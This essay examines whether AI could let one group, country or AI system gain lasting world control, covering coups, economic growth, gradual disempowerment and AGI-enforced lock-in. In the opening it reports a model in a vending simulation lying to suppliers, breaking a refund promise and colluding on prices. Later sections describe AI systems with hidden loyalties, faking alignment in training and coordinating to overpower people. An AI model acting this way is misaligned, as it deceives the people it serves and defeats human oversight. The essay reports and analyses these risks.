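Running a shop is closer to the work Hayek had in mind. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. The model chose the stock and set the prices but failed to make a profit. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and staff talked it into discounts. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, although people could still persuade them to consider bad deals.

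Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine. In the first version, from February 2025, each model began with $500. The best one finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But even the best models had runs in which they misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a longer version of the test.

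The model's methods were less reassuring. Instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it lied to suppliers about its other offers. When several models ran competing machines, it got the others to agree on higher prices. An economy run by many such agents would need some way to catch them lying, whether they reported to a planner or sold to the public.

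## Whether one group or system could get ahead of all others

A planner that knew enough to run the world's economy still couldn't run it if other governments could ignore its orders. It would need what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes his definition of this as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Whoever has such a lead may not use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, though its few bombs might not have been enough.

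At least five routes could lead to a single authority, and each could stop short of it.

| Route | What it would take | How it could stop short |
|---|---|---|
| A few people seize a state with AI | AI that replaces the soldiers and officials they would otherwise need | Other countries stay independent |
| One economy outgrows the rest | Growth that keeps accelerating, and technology that others can't copy | Rivals copy the technology and trade with one another |
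| An AI system takes power for itself | Goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to overpower them | People stop it, or several AI systems share power |
| Countries agree on a common authority, perhaps after a catastrophe | Strong states that are willing to give up independence | They agree only on a narrow treaty |
| Power drifts to machines | Firms and governments that gain by handing over more and more decisions | Many competing systems end up in charge |

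### Seizing a state

A very small group can start a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites research that found sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But these coups worked only because the rest of the army did not stop them, and the new rulers still needed officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going.

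In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for other people. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks, and they thought such systems were far beyond the AI of the time. They describe three things that would make a coup more likely.

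One group could get ahead of all others through AI that is loyal to a single leader. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an army of robots might obey whomever its designers put in charge. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. This could make a coup possible later, even if nobody involved is planning one.

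An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while secretly serving the head of the company that built it. If AI systems designed their successors, they could pass this loyalty on without any employee knowing. Researchers have already trained models with hidden goals, although 80,000 Hours describes these examples as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties by examining training data and testing a model in many situations. This would be harder if the company limited their access, or if its AI was much more advanced than theirs.

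The last danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials might be the only people who could use the most capable systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. These copies could advise a leader on how to win control of the army, or help hide a secret loyalty, so exclusive access would make the other two dangers worse.

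Competition between AI companies lowers the risk, but executives or officials could still misuse the systems they control. The first two dangers also depend on governments and armies giving AI important jobs. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030 at 30 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country. Forethought thinks they could go on to control the world if that country was far enough ahead in AI, so this route to global control also depends on how large a national lead can become.

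### Growing faster than everyone else

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, simply by becoming much richer than the rest of the world combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a simple example of how a lead could grow. Two economies follow the same path, on which output at time t is

E(t) = e^(t²)

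but one of them is a unit of time ahead. The leader's output divided by the follower's is then

e^((t + 1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's lead | Lead if output grew as e^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 20-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 8,103 | 55 | 148-fold | 2.7-fold |

Under ordinary exponential growth, both economies grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their sizes never changes. On the accelerating path, the leader always grows faster because it is further along.

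The example gives the leader a very large head start, with 73 per cent of combined output at time 0. If the leader were only a tenth of a unit ahead, the ratio of its output to the follower's would be e^(0.2t + 0.01), which starts at 1.01 and reaches 20 only when the follower's output has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁷. Growth would hit physical limits long before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think solar farms in space could raise energy use about a billionfold. When the follower's output had grown a billionfold, the leader's would be only about 2.5 times as large, so on this path a small lead does not become decisive before growth reaches its limits.

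The result also depends on growth that keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $250,000 a year, with running costs of $25,000. It pays for itself in less than six months, and its earnings can buy more robots. But if the number of robots doubled every six months in every country, the leader's share would stay the same. To pull ahead, the leader would need the doubling time to keep getting shorter, for example because a larger economy could do more research. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

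### More than half of the world economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse's example also treats the two economies as separate. Forethought uses a different formula, in which a trading bloc's growth rate is proportional to its current output:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the bloc's output at the start, and k is a constant. If two blocs start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.001, the larger initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent.

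| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it has to fail before then, but it shows why trade matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with one another. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

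A company would have to grow much more than a country would to outgrow the rest of the world. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 per cent of world output. But roughly half of world output pays for human work, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a company with a monopoly on AI that could do all that work might grow very large. Forethought considers a company outgrowing the world less likely than a country doing so, but still plausible.

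A country that cut itself off from trade would also need to make everything that growth requires. No country can currently do this for advanced chips. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that the American company Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, while TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. TSMC in turn depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Each step is highly concentrated, but different countries control them, so each country can put pressure on the others.

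Forethought replies that a leading country might accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. With output doubling every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. This assumes that every country loses the same share of its output, but a country that could no longer get chipmaking machines might lose a much larger share than the country that made them.

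### Keeping technology from spreading

Followers can copy what the leader invents, and Forethought finds this objection the hardest to answer. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved when the model did more computation. A country that sold chips or robots abroad could hardly stop its rivals from taking them apart to copy them.

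The leader's own companies would also help technology spread. An American AI company could earn a lot by advising German factories on building better robots, and if several companies competed for that business, much of the profit would stay in Germany, along with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

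Getting ahead of all others would be easier after a coup, because the new rulers could ignore companies and voters. Automated research might also reduce leaks. Spies and departing employees now carry ideas between companies and countries, but they would have few secrets to share if AI systems did nearly all the research.

Members of a bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else would also have to trust one another. If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy and 51 of them shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later shut out the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country would not have this problem if its government could stop regions from breaking away.

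A country could also gain resources from space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could become far richer than all others without taking anything from them. But if several countries could reach space, each might take a share roughly in line with its existing strength. Forethought therefore thinks space would make a leader dominant only if a slight lead let it claim almost everything.

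### An AI system that acts for itself

An AI system could also take power without a human leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the usual argument that a system whose goals conflict with people's would have reason to prevent them from changing or stopping it. Developers now correct bad behaviour when they see it, but a capable system could behave well during training and wait until it had copied itself widely or gained access to important computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour to serve longer-term goals.

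A system that hid its goals would still have to overpower people and any other AI systems they used against it. Copies of one model might cooperate because they had the same goals, which would bring them close to the single agency in Bostrom's idea of a singleton. Systems from different companies might have less in common, and could expose one another's plans, fight, or divide the world between them. If they divided the world, there would be no singleton, but people would still have lost control.

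A general who relied on an army of robots would have to worry that they might turn on him, which could make a coup less attractive. But if he mistook a deceptive system for a loyal one, he might help it take power, and his own rule could be short.

### Agreement after a catastrophe

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis allows for a world authority that countries create willingly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think major powers might agree to stronger global government to manage very fast technological change and avoid races with one another. A disaster could make them more willing, but the strongest countries would still have to trust the new authority more than their own weapons.

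The United States proposed something like this in 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all potentially dangerous uses of atomic energy, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

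The Second World War gave countries as strong a reason to cooperate as any disaster in modern history, and only the United States had the atomic bomb. Even so, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk. Better ways to check on each other might have helped by letting the United States disarm in stages while inspectors watched Soviet laboratories. An agreement on AI chips could work in a similar way.

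### A drift that nobody chose

People might also lose control gradually, without a coup or treaty. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part, and that this reason weakens as AI does more of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this process as people willingly handing over influence to more capable systems, one step at a time.

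Suppose a bank lets AI approve loans, with managers checking each decision. A rival drops the checks and wins customers by answering them within a minute. The first bank then drops its checks too. Regulators, faced with millions of decisions a day, start using AI to supervise the banks. Each step may save money or improve the service, yet eventually no person understands why the banks lend to some towns and not to others.

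This process can leave even rulers with little control, whereas the intelligence curse concerns rulers who no longer need the public. It need not produce a single authority, because thousands of AI-run companies and dozens of AI-run governments might keep competing, with none able to overrule the rest. This would be closer to the harmful competition that Bostrom hoped a singleton would stop.

A single authority could emerge if everyone came to depend on the same AI supplier. 80,000 Hours imagines an American company, Apex AI, that gets three of the nine seats on a government council for AI and supplies the systems the council uses. These systems write most of the proposals and advise the members who vote on them, always with a slight bias towards Apex. When the president tries to block a merger that would help the company, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the attempt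 fails. By 2035 the company's leaders could take over openly but have no need to. This fictional scenario assumes that rival companies and independent experts fail to notice the bias for years.

### How long AI companies have stayed ahead

Recent experience suggests that AI companies find it hard to keep a lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

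These figures may exaggerate how often one company overtakes another, because the index ranks models rather than companies. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for instance, OpenAI's o3-pro comes straight after OpenAI's o3. Countries have also changed places much less often than models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14).

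Models that anyone can download are also close behind. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the gap may be somewhat longer than four months.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong argues that if the ECI is the right measure, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business, because the top model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. But that percentage can be misleading, because 6 per cent of a score of 150 is 9 points, or almost eight months of progress at the recent pace.

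### What could make a lead last

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI took over AI research. At the present pace of 14 points a year, a company that is four months ahead leads by fewer than 5 points. If automation then made its research ten times faster, it would gain about 47 points in the next four months, which would take more than three years at the present pace. A rival that automated its research four months later could start to catch up, especially if the leader had run out of easy improvements. But the leader would have had those months to use its advantage, perhaps to slow the rival down.

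MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers would probably speed up overall technological progress about tenfold, bringing a century's worth within ten years. They expect less progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

The cost of advanced AI also keeps most competitors out. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A free model that nearly matches the best one does less to help others compete if only a few companies can afford to run millions of copies.

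Public rankings also leave out capabilities that companies keep for selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners were using it to fix them before its public release. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release, according to Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours expects access to become more restricted as AI capabilities become more dangerous.

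These restrictions are reasonable because criminals could use the same tools to break into hospitals or banks. The partners also included many independent organisations, so no single leader had sole use of the model. But the restrictions mean outsiders have to trust a company's account of what its best systems can do and who is using them. If one company's private lead grew to a year or more, the public rankings might not show it.

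### Nuclear weapons

A large lead in AI or wealth would not by itself protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Suppose a rival could fire 200 warheads in response to an attack, and a missile defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even if the chance of stopping each warhead were 99.9 per cent, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one city was hit, a risk few leaders would take to rule the world.

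These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently. A leader with much better AI might find a way to disable all the warheads at once, for example by locating every submarine or breaking into the systems that send launch orders. The leader would have to be very sure that this would work, and could hardly test it in advance.

Deterrence works better against an invasion than against slow growth. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because another country's economy has become larger. But a country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack while it still could, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn. The period just before one side gained a decisive strategic advantage could therefore be more dangerous than the years before or after it.

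### Slow adoption

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt predictions of sudden change, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that useful inventions take decades to spread through an economy. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and armies may be even slower to adopt AI, since mistakes there can kill people or take away their freedom.

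If they are right, a company could lead in AI for years without gaining much power over anything else, and its rivals would have time to catch up. Slow adoption would also delay the moment when governments no longer needed soldiers and officials. But slow adoption protects less well against a leader who doesn't depend on existing institutions. A company could use its AI for its own research, or build an automated factory from scratch, without waiting for other institutions to change their procedures. The factory would still need land, power and permits, which could take years to get.

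### What experts expect

Experts think that AI could concentrate power, but few surveys cover a single world authority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

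On average, the experts estimated an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", with a margin of error from about 12 to 25 per cent. Their average estimate was 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. About 24 per cent of the experts put this category among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

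These numbers probably overstate the risk somewhat. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join such a study, and the experts estimated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a good forecasting record do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that failure to control advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which the typical researcher gave a 20 per cent chance to explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. If progress is not explosive, a lead of a few months is much less likely to become decisive.

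None of these figures is the probability of a singleton. Even Stead and Hobbs's proposed definition of extreme power concentration includes rule by a small group, which might consist of several rivals. The Delphi study's threshold was much lower, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. That is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a few companies with too much market power could cause such a loss without ruling anyone.

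## Whether such an order would last

A supreme authority that treated people badly for 20 years and then fell would be a disaster, but the survivors could build something better. If it lasted for a million years, almost everyone who ever lived might live under it. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse for a very long time. No government has come close to achieving it. Judging whether a supreme authority with advanced AI could do so requires asking why past dictatorships ended and whether the same things could end this one.

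### How dictators have lost power

A dictator's fall often does little for freedom. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), collected data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. When an autocrat loses power, elected leaders may take over, someone from the same ruling group may carry on the regime, or a different group may set up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes went from one autocracy to another. If a world authority handed out everyone's food and housing, a successful revolt might leave that system in place and change only who ran it.

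In a 1999 study, Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. These averages correspond to yearly chances of collapse of roughly 11, 7 and 4 per cent.

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 rulers who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways that broke their country's rules.

| Who or what removed the ruler | Rulers | Share |
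|---|---|---|
| People inside the government, including the army | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power | 16 | 5% |

The people closest to a dictator have therefore been the greatest danger, and they are also the people AI might replace.

### Rulers who die

Svolik's figures leave out natural deaths, which rarely bring down a regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in about nine in ten cases.

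A new ruler may be much less brutal, though. The economist Bryan Caplan made succession central to *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts from it on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's. He argues that totalitarian states with freer neighbours fall behind if they keep their future leaders away from foreign influence, but that those leaders may stop believing in the system if they are exposed to it. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada.

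Caplan claims on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin would have held on by murdering a few million people. This may explain why Soviet leaders used so little force at the end, but not why they needed reforms. Their economy had almost stopped growing, and mass murder would not have restored growth.

North Korea has solved the succession problem so far by passing power from father to son. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, John Alcorn doubts this is reliable, because a ruthless father may have a milder son and a single family offers few candidates.

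A ruler who never died would not need a successor. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Stalin wanted power for himself, so each copy would want to be the ruler. Copies would be more reliable if they all wanted the same thing for the world, such as obedience to a particular constitution.

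Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the main political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the freer neighbours. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and says on Econlib (2008) that he has never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* doesn't consider this kind of lock-in particularly likely, because the regime would face serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

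Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government. His evidence is that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is a good argument against rushing into grand economic plans, but a much weaker one against a treaty on nuclear weapons, because arms races don't usually ease on their own.

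### Soldiers who refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days. In both cases the regime had enough weapons to win, but too few people were willing to use them.

Machines could remove this protection, and surveillance could help a ruler find opponents before they marched. But engineers would still have to maintain the machines and update their software, and they would be as dangerous to the ruler as generals are now. If AI systems did that work too, the ruler would depend entirely on those systems obeying.

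Machines also can't prevent quarrels among the people who command them. Suppose a council of seven controls the robots, and any five members can give an order. If two blocs of three quarrel, neither can give orders even with the seventh member's support. The council can avoid this deadlock by requiring only four votes, but then one bloc needs only the seventh member to turn the robots on the other. A single ruler avoids both problems, but one person's death or change of mind matters more.

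### The dictator's information problem

Fear makes people obey but also lie, so the more they fear a ruler, the harder it is for the ruler to find out what they really think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose 40 per cent of people oppose a ruler, but only one opponent in twenty dares to say so. A survey then finds 2 per cent opposed. If real opposition rises to 60 per cent, the survey finds 3 per cent. The ruler has lost the majority, but the survey result has changed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

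An AI system trained on such answers would learn what people say when they are afraid. It could also use private messages, purchases and movements, but it would still need examples of real opponents to learn from. In 1937 Stalin's police gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, and local officers labeled enough people "enemies" to meet them. A system trained on those records would have learned to pick out the kinds of people the police arrested, whether or not they opposed the regime.

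Fear can also distort reports of simple facts. In 1958, Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share based on the false reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. Satellites and sensors could now measure a harvest without asking anyone, so AI would help much more to expose this kind of lie than to uncover hidden opinions.

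To last, such an order would also need a ruler who listened to good advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, tries to explain disastrous decisions such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. In its theory, repression raises the stakes of losing power, so the ruler picks advisers for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. A ruler with AI advisers would get the same bad advice if he kept the versions that agreed with him and deleted the rest, even though an AI need not fear prison.

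Bad information doesn't always bring down a ruler. Hitler's mistake was fatal because the Soviet Union fought back, but Mao stayed in power until he died, 14 years after the famine ended. A supreme authority would have no rival to exploit its mistakes, so it could stay in power even if they caused people to starve.

### Economic failure and foreign rivals

Foreign armies removed Hitler in 1945 and both Pol Pot and Idi Amin in 1979. A true singleton would face no such threat unless part of it broke away.

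Economic failure would also be less dangerous to a regime with no rivals. The Soviet Union had to keep up with American weapons, but a world government could stay poor without falling behind anyone. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, though foreign food aid helped. A world authority could not get aid from abroad, but if machines did the policing, it would need only enough energy and spare parts to keep them running.

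### How small the risk has to be

Suppose a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year. Its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having collapsed, is

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (−ln(1 − p))

For small risks this is roughly 0.69 ÷ p.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 34 years | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | About 690 years | 37% |
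| 0.001% | About 69,000 years | 99% |

Removing the biggest cause of collapse is not nearly enough to reach the last row of the table. A regime has to remove almost every cause, including ones nobody has thought of. If a ruler has a 6 per cent yearly risk of being overthrown, and robots end all coups by insiders, Svolik's figures suggest that about a third of the risk would remain. That is roughly 2 per cent, the first row of the table. Or suppose five separate causes each add 0.4 per cent to the yearly risk. A regime that removes four of them still has a half-life of only about 170 years.

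Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent also implies a very stable regime. If a totalitarian world government had an even chance of emerging, his estimate would require a one in ten chance that it then lasted 1,000 years. Its yearly chance of collapse would be about 0.23 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what Geddes's average implies for single-party regimes.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but AI might keep reducing it.

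### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove almost every cause of collapse. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in as a singleton run by AGI whose values don't change.

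1. Computers can store goals without loss. People forget, and each generation reinterprets what it inherits, but a file can be copied exactly.
2. AI systems can carry out those goals faithfully, even in situations that their makers did not foresee.
3. The systems can resist disruption from rebels, rivals and natural disasters.

The first step is the safest. Suppose the goals and the AI that interprets them take up 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. With three copies and a yearly majority vote on every bit, about 30 bits would still go wrong each year. With eleven copies, six would have to fail at the same place in the same year, and the yearly chance of any error in the file would be about 5 in 10²¹. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so copying protects better against decay than against someone with access to all of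 the copies.

The third step, preventing disruption, would be hard for a country with strong rivals and much easier for a singleton. Even for a singleton, it depends on the second step, because the police and soldiers would themselves be AI systems. Whether the order lasts therefore depends mostly on the second step.

MacAskill describes how the second step might work. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The power makes every military and police robot obey the constitution, and has the AGI watch for attempts to build disloyal robots. The power also keeps copies of the original AGI in several places. Because later versions will learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still agree with it. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

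Reloading the original would catch gradual drift, but it can't show that the original interpreted its instructions correctly. Suppose the constitution gives every person an equal ration, and people later learn to copy their minds. If each copy counts as a person, someone who makes 999 copies gets a thousand rations. The founders never considered whether copies count, so even if the original AGI gives the same answer for a million years, nobody can say whether the order has locked in what they meant.

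Copies can also share a mistake, just as investors who consult the same AI model may all turn down the same good idea. One remedy is to use AI systems with different designs, but these may disagree about what the constitution requires, and somebody then has to decide which is right. A singleton would need this disagreement more than an ordinary state does, because it has no outside rival to expose its errors, even though the disagreement makes perfect lock-in harder.

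### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it could easily have turned out differently, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good or bad the long-term future is likely to be. This covers more than regimes that never change. For example, if either the United States or China became dominant after building superintelligence, its government might later change completely, but which country had become dominant could still matter a million years later.

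The main reason for doubt is that almost nothing in history has lasted that long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that past upheaval doesn't rule out future stability, so he also gives reasons to expect history to settle. Besides ending death from old age, technology might let people choose the next generation's values, or fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. Eventually there might also be few inventions left to make, so new technology would stop upsetting the existing order.

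Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. MacAskill points out that a ruler who could design willing servants from the start would not need to watch or terrorise them. He therefore expects that most people under such a ruler would sincerely support the regime.

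A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in the first stage, and the chance halves in each later stage. Its chance of never falling is

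0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65 per cent

If the chance of falling stays at 20 per cent a stage, the regime has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk halves from one stage to the next, but the regime is still certain to fall eventually.

### Rulers who change their minds

Even if nobody could overthrow a world dictator, the order could still change if the dictator later gave up power or thought hard about what is right. MacAskill accepts that this might happen but doubts that it is likely, because people who fight their way to absolute power tend to be more narcissistic and cruel than most, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument.

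Even a carefully chosen successor may not want what the old ruler wanted. Franco picked Prince Juan Carlos, supervised his education and said he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up". Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain was a democracy with a new constitution. An immortal ruler would have far longer to change his mind. If the chance of his changing course were 0.1 per cent a year, he would more likely than not do so within 700 years. However, a ruler who foresaw this might make his own beliefs permanent, using the same technology that could fix other people's.

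### What exactly would last

A ruler, a goal and a division of property could each become permanent without the other two.

| What lasts | What could still change | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler | What the ruler wants, and therefore what everyone gets | The ruler dies, loses power or gives it up |
| An objective function | Who runs the system, and how it pursues the goal | Someone rewrites the goal, or the system misreads it |
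| A distribution of property | What the owners do with it | The owners sell it, give it away or lose it by force |

People could appeal to a human ruler's doubts, but an algorithm with a fixed objective would have none. Suppose a planner must give each person 2,500 calories a day and 30 square metres of floor space while using as little energy as possible. These allowances may be generous now, but in 500 years people may care much more about something the goal leaves out. The planner would still minimise energy use, and would treat any attempt to change its goal as an obstacle to achieving it.

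A distribution of property could last even without a singleton. MacAskill considers a world in which defending territory is much easier than conquering it, as may be true of other star systems. Whoever claimed a star first could keep it indefinitely, so the rule for dividing the stars would matter a great deal. First come, first served would favour whoever had the most power when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement might begin early, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. This kind of lock-in would be looser than the other two because owners could still trade, but people who started with nothing would have little to trade.

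### Locking in a liberal order

Lock-in sounds less alarming if the order protects free speech, elections and private life. MacAskill presents the case for locking in such an order, which is that leaving the future open means accepting the risk that fascists will one day take over. He thinks the American founders might end up shaping the very distant future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into its AI.

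If an AGI enforced a constitution, people could lose the ability to correct its founders' wrongs. The US Constitution required the return of escaped slaves, and forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Fifteen states still allowed slavery in 1860. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so those fifteen could have blocked abolition by amendment until the country had 60 states, and it has only 50 today. Slavery ended because of a civil war, which an AGI enforcing the constitution would presumably have prevented.

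People in 1789 could not have listed everything they were wrong about, and people today can't either. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may come partly from new generations who grow up without their parents' certainties. A liberal order that designed its children to love it would lose this source of criticism, even if it never censored anyone.

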